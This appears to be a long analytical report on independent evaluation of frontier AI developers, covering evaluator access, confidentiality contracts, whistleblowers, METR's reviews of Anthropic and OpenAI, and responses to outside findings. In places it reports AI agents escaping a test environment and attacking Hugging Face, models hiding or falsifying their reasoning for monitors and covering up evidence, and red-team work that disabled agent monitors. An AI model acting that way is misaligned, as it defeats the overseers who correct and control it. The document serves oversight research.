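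These accidents show that evaluators need better containment, but so do developers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's own testing environment, so keeping outsiders away would not have prevented the attack.

### Models that nobody outside can use

Outsiders can't query a model that its developer uses only internally. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its staff used the unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Such a model can still affect the public if it writes code for later models or produces training data for them.

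A developer may have good reasons not to sell a model, such as strong hacking abilities or unresolved safety problems. But these reasons make an outside check more important, and they don't justify withholding the model from a trusted evaluator. METR has assessed agents inside four developers, which shows that such access is possible.

### What evaluators agree to before they start

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025). Assessors may use their work in research publications if the use isn't commercial, it reveals no confidential information without permission, and OpenAI has reviewed and approved it in writing beforehand. Confidential information includes the assessor's own work product and the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date.

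Another excerpt has looser terms. It lifts the confidentiality duty from noncommercial research based on a publicly available version, and from most other information after two years, though trade secrets stay protected. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so terms may differ between assessors. The restrictions are tightest for unreleased models, where nobody else can check the result.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular published after such reviews. Confidentiality justifies removing secrets from a report but not controlling its conclusions, and a company that thinks a report is inaccurate can publish a reply. OpenAI still deserves credit for releasing the contract excerpts, because the contracts' own terms are confidential too.

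If a developer can block an evaluator's findings, readers can infer less when the evaluator reports no problem. Suppose readers think there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that an evaluator free to publish would find and report a real flaw 80% of the time. If that evaluator reports nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to about 17%. If the developer would block half of all reports of flaws, the probability falls only to about 38%. If the developer would block all of them, it stays at 50%.

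These figures are invented, and nothing in OpenAI's post suggests that it has blocked a critical report. But if it did block one, the evaluator might not be free to tell anyone. Readers should therefore give little weight to silence from an evaluator under such a contract unless the evaluator states what the company removed, as METR did in its pilot report.

OpenAI's chief executive has since promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

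### Terms of service and legal protection

Researchers without a contract must work under developers' terms of service, which commonly forbid users to get around safeguards or reverse-engineer a model, even though safety tests often require this. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argued that the risk of losing an account or being sued discourages independent research. Midjourney, for example, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could produce close copies of film stills.

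A researcher and a criminal may send the same requests, and an automatic system can't be expected to tell them apart. That excuses some mistaken suspensions, but a company can still let researchers appeal or register in advance.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who research its models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect their accounts, perhaps by letting universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies. Companies already make similar promises to security researchers who look for software bugs.

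A 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, added proposals for a standard form for reporting flaws and a centre that would pass reports to every affected developer, because one jailbreak often works on several companies' models.

Changing copyright law alone would not solve the problem. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI safety research from the ban on circumventing digital locks, because it thought the obstacles came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms. A safe harbour would also not give researchers access to a model that isn't for sale.

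### Results that nobody can repeat

Even a published result can become impossible to check after the developer changes its product. In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it reproduce parts of its training data. OpenAI later blocked such requests, which was sensible but meant that nobody could confirm the original finding on the live product.

Withdrawing a model can disrupt a lot of research. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, an early code-writing model (not the later coding agent of the same name). Narayanan and Kapoor counted about a hundred academic papers that had relied on the model. After complaints, OpenAI kept it available to researchers who applied.

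A company can reasonably stop offering old models to millions of customers, since they take up chips it could use for new ones. Running an old model occasionally for researchers takes much less computing power. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, but this helps outsiders only if they can also use the models. Charnock and colleagues add that lasting access to the same version would let others repeat a test, making it harder for a developer to report only its best runs.

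Money is an obstacle too. Suppose one trial of an AI agent costs $5. The 3,000 failure-free trials needed to rule out a failure rate above 0.1% would then cost $15,000, and ruling out a rate above one in a million would cost $15 million. A frontier developer could easily pay $15 million, but few university departments could.

OpenAI cited cost and expertise as reasons for having outsiders review, rather than repeat, one test of gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it released in 2025. For the test, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what criminals could do with it. Outside assessors examined the methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the process in response to some of their recommendations and explained why it rejected others. This was a reasonable compromise, especially because people with enough computing power could repeat the experiment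 later using the public weights. With a closed model, they would also need the developer's permission.

### Who pays the evaluators?

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or with free use of its models. Some decline, and the company says payment never depends on the result. But an assessor that relies on this income still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Even an assessor that raises funds elsewhere can get access to an unreleased model only from the company.

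A dispute in October 2026 raised concerns about whether that access would last. OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to Korbak, OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or limiting its access. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of violations of its information policies, and did not link the firings to METR. It gave no details, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right.

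Evaluators may have loyalties besides those to the companies that pay them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophes. Such ties could bias an evaluator toward alarming conclusions, just as dependence on developers could bias it toward reassuring ones. Publishing the methods and data addresses both biases better than looking for an evaluator with no opinions.

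Making outside assessment compulsory wouldn't be enough either. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### Secrecy by governments

Governments can sometimes get access that other outsiders lack, but they don't always share what they learn. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, June 2026) cited reports that the Trump administration had told the Commerce Department's AI testing body to stop publishing assessments of leading models.

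The administration also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release, but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text and related records on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act and later sued. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

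On October 30 the White House's cyber office refused to release anything further. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government withheld all 60 pages of the 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal discussions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the office refused despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

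Security is a good reason to keep some details secret. Publishing a government's test questions about biological weapons might help someone build one, and developers could train their models to pass the test. It is harder to see why the public can't know which models the framework covers or what legal authority the government relies on. Protect Democracy asked for records on the legal authority, and the government maintained that it couldn't separate out even part of a document for release.

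The secrecy also makes companies' claims harder to interpret. When Brockman cited a US government review of Astra, readers could not find out what the reviewers had tested or what result would have worried them. The UK institute, by contrast, published its own account of the July tests in which AI agents went out of bounds, even though it was embarrassing.

### What insiders have revealed

When formal checks fail, the public often depends on people who work at the companies. Jacob Coxon, who had done pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that those who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes him as putting the chance above 10% within ten years.

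Together these statements are strong evidence that some senior researchers hold this belief, but weaker evidence that it is true. Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away.

Coxon also wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. But Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, and was worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. He had worked there for four months and left two months before he would have received any shares, so he had no financial reason to exaggerate Anthropic's power. He still owned shares in OpenAI. His testimony is useful for learning what his colleagues feared, but it includes fairly little about what Anthropic had done wrong.

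David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). When he resigned in October after three and a half years, he argued that the rush between launches left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes his objection that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow larger as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

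Readers can assess part of that argument without trusting Robinson, because OpenAI openly defends learning from gradual release and has disclosed several failures. His description of the culture depends more on his judgement, but he was in a good position to observe it. His argument doesn't show that any particular figure in the 12 reports is wrong.

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some said the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for their monitors.

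Two dozen sources are much better than one, but they aren't a random sample of the thousands of staff at the two companies, and several may have heard the same story from the same colleague. Because they are anonymous, readers can't check what each of them saw or stood to gain. Employees who own shares, for example, might benefit from a story about how powerful their company's models are.

The companies' statements support parts of the account. OpenAI had already admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than it would like, and it told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Neither reply confirms that the models are uncontrollable, a claim that an evaluator with access to the test records could settle.

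Specific claims are generally the most useful testimony, because a company can disprove false ones. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on controlling superintelligence. Tech Brew repeats a *New Yorker* report that the team received only 1% to 2%. If that is false, OpenAI could publish the real figure. The report is also consistent with a 2024 complaint by Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, that he struggled to get enough computing power.

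A resignation by itself is harder to interpret. After several departures from OpenAI in 2024, Lawfare argued that safety researchers who believed AI was deadly serious would quit only if the company had abandoned safety work. But people also leave because of exhaustion, personal quarrels or a better opportunity elsewhere, and Leike went on to do similar work at Anthropic. Departing employees' accounts of what they saw are better evidence than their departure.

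Court cases can reveal documents that no employee would give to a reporter. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, made public a 2015 email from Altman to Musk about building AGI before Google does. Such documents are valuable because they weren't written for the public. But the lawyers on each side choose the ones that help them win, so it helps to look for the rest of an exchange before drawing conclusions from one message.

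### How far the law protects whistleblowers

Employees' silence can be as misleading as evaluators'. Until 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. The Center for AI Policy estimated that explaining a resignation could cost millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped the terms after the press reported them, but before then an outsider could easily have mistaken the lack of complaints for satisfaction.

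California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, if they have reasonable cause. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. In the EU, whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

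SB 53's protection is narrow. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act. It doesn't list newspapers or outside evaluators, so it would not clearly protect someone in Korbak's position for talking to METR. It also applies to employees responsible for managing safety risks, and Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not have counted as one.

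Anthropic's move to the stock market gives its staff another way to report some safety concerns. US law protects any employee of a listed company who reports suspected securities fraud to a supervisor or federal regulators. An engineer who believes Anthropic has misled investors about a serious safety risk can therefore report it with this protection, even if they aren't on a safety team.

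## What have evaluators with inside access established?

An outside evaluator working with a company's permission can ask for particular records and compare them with the company's public statements, while employees who speak out can describe only what they happened to see. METR has published much of this work. In about a year, it went from reading Anthropic's drafts to working in Anthropic's offices. By the end, it knew far more about the company but could show readers a smaller share of the evidence.

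### METR's first review, October 2025

In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or making decisions worse inside a government. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was low and describes how METR checked.

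Anthropic gave METR the unredacted draft in August, along with a critique by one of its own teams and sample data from its alignment tests. METR also sent the company a list of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and that METR had access to everything it needed to bring out the model's best performance. METR then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR completed only one interview before publishing. That employee's beliefs were broadly consistent with the company's answers.

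One interview is a weak check. Suppose one in ten well-informed employees knew about a serious omission and would mention it if asked. A single interview would have a 10% chance of uncovering it, and 15 interviews would have about a 79% chance.

METR's written questions also led to a correction that no outside reader of the finished report could have prompted. Anthropic first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing, as Google later found. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

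METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but thought that recognising a test, or keeping quiet about a bad goal, might be simple enough for the model to do without written reasoning. If so, the model could behave well whenever it recognised a test, and the company's alignment tests would be weaker evidence than Anthropic thought. METR also asked how Anthropic had determined that sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data would be complex. The complexity depends on a company's precautions, and without any, the models of 2025 might have been able to do these things.

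METR still accepted the conclusion, largely because Opus 4 wasn't very capable and because of experience with earlier models. The first reason weakens as models become more capable.

METR also couldn't check some things. For example, it had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR admitted that its process would not hold up against a developer that tried to game it. A developer could leave an awkward document out of the package, and reviewers wouldn't know to ask for it.

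Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, and changed nothing. Anthropic's redactions to its own report were small, and METR thought only the redacted computing estimates and some redacted details about Opus 4.1 were material to its assessment.

### Attacking the monitors from inside

According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member then spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

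METR (2026) reports that a researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. A model does that kind of planning in its chain of thought, so METR concluded that the models of the time would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

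METR's conclusion holds only while models need to write their plans down. A model that could plan an attack without writing much would be in roughly the same position as the researcher, who succeeded. OpenAI later admitted that Astra is harder to monitor than the company would like, which is a reason to test newer models before extending the conclusion to them.

The exercise was part of METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which it published in May 2026 after a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The subject was rogue deployment, in which AI agents run inside a company but beyond its control. In its earlier reviews, METR had asked whether Anthropic's argument supported its conclusion. Here METR chose the threat and made its own assessment, so it could look at dangers that a company might have left out of its own report.

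METR assessed the four weeks from February 16 to March 16. The fixed window makes the findings easy to interpret, but they went out of date quickly. They were two months old when they were published, and Astra came out less than four months after that.

In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that people can't fully trust, each sent one person to do a similar exercise at OpenAI. They too had three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities. Since testers found vulnerabilities so quickly at both companies, other developers' monitors probably have some too. These tests are better for showing that a vulnerability exists than for estimating how likely a model is to exploit it.

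### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

Evaluators can also investigate after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could do this when AI agents take sophisticated actions against people's intentions. It covers the questions investigators should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings.

METR later listed among its work a brief independent investigation of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, including how they behaved, reasoned and worked together. Its president, Chris Painter, also gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident and similar problems across the industry.

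An investigation like this can explain behaviour that no tester had planned for, which ordinary evaluations often miss. It can't show how often such behaviour happens, because it starts from a known case. It also depends on intact records, since an agent that can edit its own logs can mislead an outside investigator as easily as it can mislead the company. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as any other critical security system.

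### Embedded evaluators after September 2026

In September Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, and on October 15 the company said it had started. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's arrangement as "employee-like access". Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks.

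The press reported the terms in more detail. Six METR staff reportedly have company hardware, a place to work, and can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). METR can reportedly publish its safety conclusions without Anthropic's veto (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but Anthropic can still require it to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

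Five days later, METR published one more review under older terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they had agreed to do the work before the new arrangement. They relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or blocked its publication. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. But reviewers who know that a company can veto their work may write differently, even if the company never uses that power.

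Giving an evaluator access close to that of staff also makes it a more attractive target for thieves, and Anthropic now has to rely on METR's security as well as its own. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

Anthropic's other large partner is the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the combined figure in its headline. That would average $400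 million a year, whereas METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. However, the planned investment isn't a binding commitment, and it is meant to build evaluation capacity generally rather than to fund checks on Anthropic specifically.

Anthropic acknowledged in the Accenture announcement that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. The company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has held early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

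By mid-September the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft had joined Amodei in calling for embedded evaluators, according to the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Companies that signed a White House accord that month, including Anthropic, also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI's three-week monitoring test was a step forward, but it falls well short of the access Altman promised. METR has also run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An evaluator in a pilot lasting a few weeks has much less chance of noticing a problem than a permanent team would.

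### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

METR published its most important findings on November 5 in two documents. One is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's methods. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, starting on August 12. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but didn't pay it.

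METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The published evidence comes mainly from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI developed the index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

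The result depends a good deal on METR's method, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for the drop. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean the 1.9 partly reflects a poor baseline. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a worse guide to real progress.

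Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for that view. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

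METR also guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic is now progressing at twice its old rate, this would mean that without AI's help it would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR is much less certain about the 80% share than about the acceleration, partly because it thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This finding may matter more than the doubling, because a one-time doubling is much less dangerous than one that leads to another. Outsiders also have a harder time checking it, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

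The main finding is limited to well-specified tasks. When Epoch AI gave models its own open-ended research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. Anthropic could therefore be making much faster progress on tasks with a clear right answer than on deciding what to research. Still, the evidence seems to have changed some minds. Mowshowitz says that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That makes it less likely that METR simply found what it expected.

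### What Anthropic had told the public in August

METR's second document of November 5 covers the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarised the public version when it came out, reporting that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production systems. AI had also made research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not yet think it was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

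METR had also read the private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators pointed to a 1.97-fold speed-up, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

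The public statement that Anthropic had "not yet" reached its threshold for automated research was literally true, since the threshold is a doubling and the figure was 1.97. But the statement left out how uncertain the company was. Readers would have thought Anthropic was some way short of the threshold, when the company thought it might already have passed it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning should come while the risk is still low, but a warning that comes months late leaves less time to prepare.

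METR (2026) thought the February report reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence. Careful outsiders could have made most of METR's criticisms of that report, but only someone with the private version could have discovered that Anthropic was less sure in August than it sounded.

Others thought METR could have reached a stronger conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the published assessment with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted text. The benchmark figures alone can't settle whether Anthropic crossed the threshold, because their confidence interval runs from well below two to well above it.

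On November 10, Anthropic said in its securities filing that it had met the threshold. It might have said so without METR's reports, because it had written the week before that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic's evidence also differed from METR's. METR estimated how much progress had already accelerated, while Anthropic relied partly on its expectations for future models.

### The evidence that readers can't see

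METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. It listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

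Readers have only the benchmark analysis and METR's statement that it saw more evidence. That statement deserves some weight because METR had good access and published its disagreements with the company. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another team might have arrived at 1.4 or 2.5 from the same data, and no third expert could examine that data to judge between them, as they could with a public dataset.

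Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, because publishing a guide to faster AI research would be a mistake if faster research is dangerous. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell how much each reason contributed to a particular redaction. The explanation also doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a second evaluator who agrees to the same confidentiality rules. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but he accepts that without them there would be no report. He wants Congress to ask for the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

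### A government test of Astra's hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provided a much simpler example of outside confirmation. OpenAI had rated Astra's hacking ability as Critical, the highest level in its framework. On December 1 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed it. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's rating of both models.

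The test was a little easier than a real attack because the network had no active defenders and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. But the network was hardened and had no deliberate way in, and both models did original security research to get through it. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, which almost any criminal could afford.

The institute ran the test with the models' safeguards off, which an ordinary subscriber can't do, and confirmed that the models are dangerous without safeguards. Checking OpenAI's more reassuring claim, that the safeguards are good enough for release, requires a different test.

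### Do the arrangements meet the critics' conditions?

Some critics doubt that evaluators who depend on a company's invitation can hold it to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those people also have desks. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to withdraw.

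Gyges wrote in September, before the six METR staff moved in. METR's November reports are some evidence that it doesn't go easy on Anthropic, but not all of them hurt the company. A finding that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast supports Amodei's argument for slowing the industry down, and it might also impress potential investors. METR's criticism of the August report is better evidence of independence, because Anthropic gained nothing from it.

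Those reports leave the objection about authority unresolved. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but METR can only publish its findings, while a regulator can order a bank to make changes.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter is more supportive of embedded evaluation but sets five conditions for it. More than a hundred people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Some signatories work for evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, so they have a professional interest in good terms. The table compares the conditions with Anthropic's two largest arrangements.

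| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Independence, including no other significant business with the developer | No payment for the November assessment, but free use of models and some social ties | Accenture also sells services based on Claude |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Met in part: METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with others in talks | Same |
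| Openness about methods, findings and terms, with a narrow, time-limited redaction process | METR can publish its conclusions and report redactions, but most of its best evidence is missing | No settled standard for reporting |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Substantial funding, but METR needs Anthropic's permission to enter | No settled system for funding |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Comparable to an employee's, according to the plan |

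Accenture's independence is the clearest problem. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, and said they would train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. If Accenture's evaluators found Claude unsafe, they would be criticising a product their colleagues were selling to clients. Faculty's staff may still do honest and skilful work, and Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help. But the arrangement doesn't seem to meet the first condition in the letter.

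Anthropic uses a different test of independence, under which evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to carry on without Anthropic's business, so it might pass that test while failing the one in the letter. The letter's test is better for this purpose because a consultant can have a good reason to avoid annoying a client even if it could survive losing that client.

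AI Evaluator Forum would let companies protect critical intellectual property interests, which could cover Anthropic's research methods. But it wants companies to allow the release of evidence as well as findings, with a time limit on the redaction process. The redactions are harder to judge because outsiders can't tell whether everything Anthropic removed was critical. Anthropic could let METR publish the missing evidence in a year or two, when those research methods may no longer help competitors much.

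The letter recommends AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations, as one way to make such conditions routine. METR, SecureBio and the evaluator Transluce adopted it early, METR in its *Frontier Risk Report*. The signatories acknowledge that far more work is needed, and they want embedded evaluation to supplement public transparency and wider access for researchers.

Standard terms are least useful against the threat of losing access. METR has enough money to carry on without free use of Claude, but it couldn't have written the November reports without inside access from Anthropic, which Anthropic can refuse next time.

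## Do developers act on outside findings and keep their commitments?

An outside evaluator can find a flaw in a closed model, but usually only the developer can fix it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, tries to measure how often developers publicly fix such flaws. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler wrote it. Casper was also the first author of the 2024 paper on black-box access.

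### How often companies respond in public

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed the findings in stages.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings: test results about an identifiable model or developer that may point to a credible safety hazard | 211 |
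| Adverse findings that met criteria for significant risk, set in advance | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86.0%) |

Using the developers' own public safety frameworks to decide what might be a hazard was a good choice, because a company can't easily dismiss a finding about a risk that its own policy treats as serious.

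They counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it. The 154 failures would therefore include any company that only made a general statement about taking safety seriously, and any that fixed the flaw quickly without saying so publicly.

Of the 179 findings, 25 (14%) had a response that counted. That share depends on both how often companies act on findings and how often they announce the fix and credit outsiders, and public records can't separate the two. If companies announce and credit every fix, they acted on 14% of the findings. If they do so for a quarter of their fixes, they acted on 56%, and if they do so for one in seven, they acted on nearly all of them.

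Companies sometimes have good reasons not to say what they did about a finding. A company that announces a fix for a jailbreak may show attackers what to try on other companies' models. A new round of safety training may also remove many flaws at once, so no single report deserves the credit. Some of the findings were at most a few months old when the study came out, so companies may still respond to them.

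The study also leaves out findings that never became public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an exit clause in an evaluator's contract could let a developer block the publication of adverse findings. OpenAI already reviews what its assessors publish. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, it said it also had the final say over what goes into its system cards. Some of the missing findings may concern problems that the company fixed before anyone published them, and others may be ones it preferred to keep private. Outsiders can't tell whether including them would raise or lower the 14%.

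The study is therefore strong evidence that outsiders usually can't find out whether a company acted on a finding, but weaker evidence that companies ignore findings. Evaluators could learn some of this themselves by repeating the original test on the company's current model, which would show whether the flaw is still there. If the flaw is gone, the test wouldn't show why.

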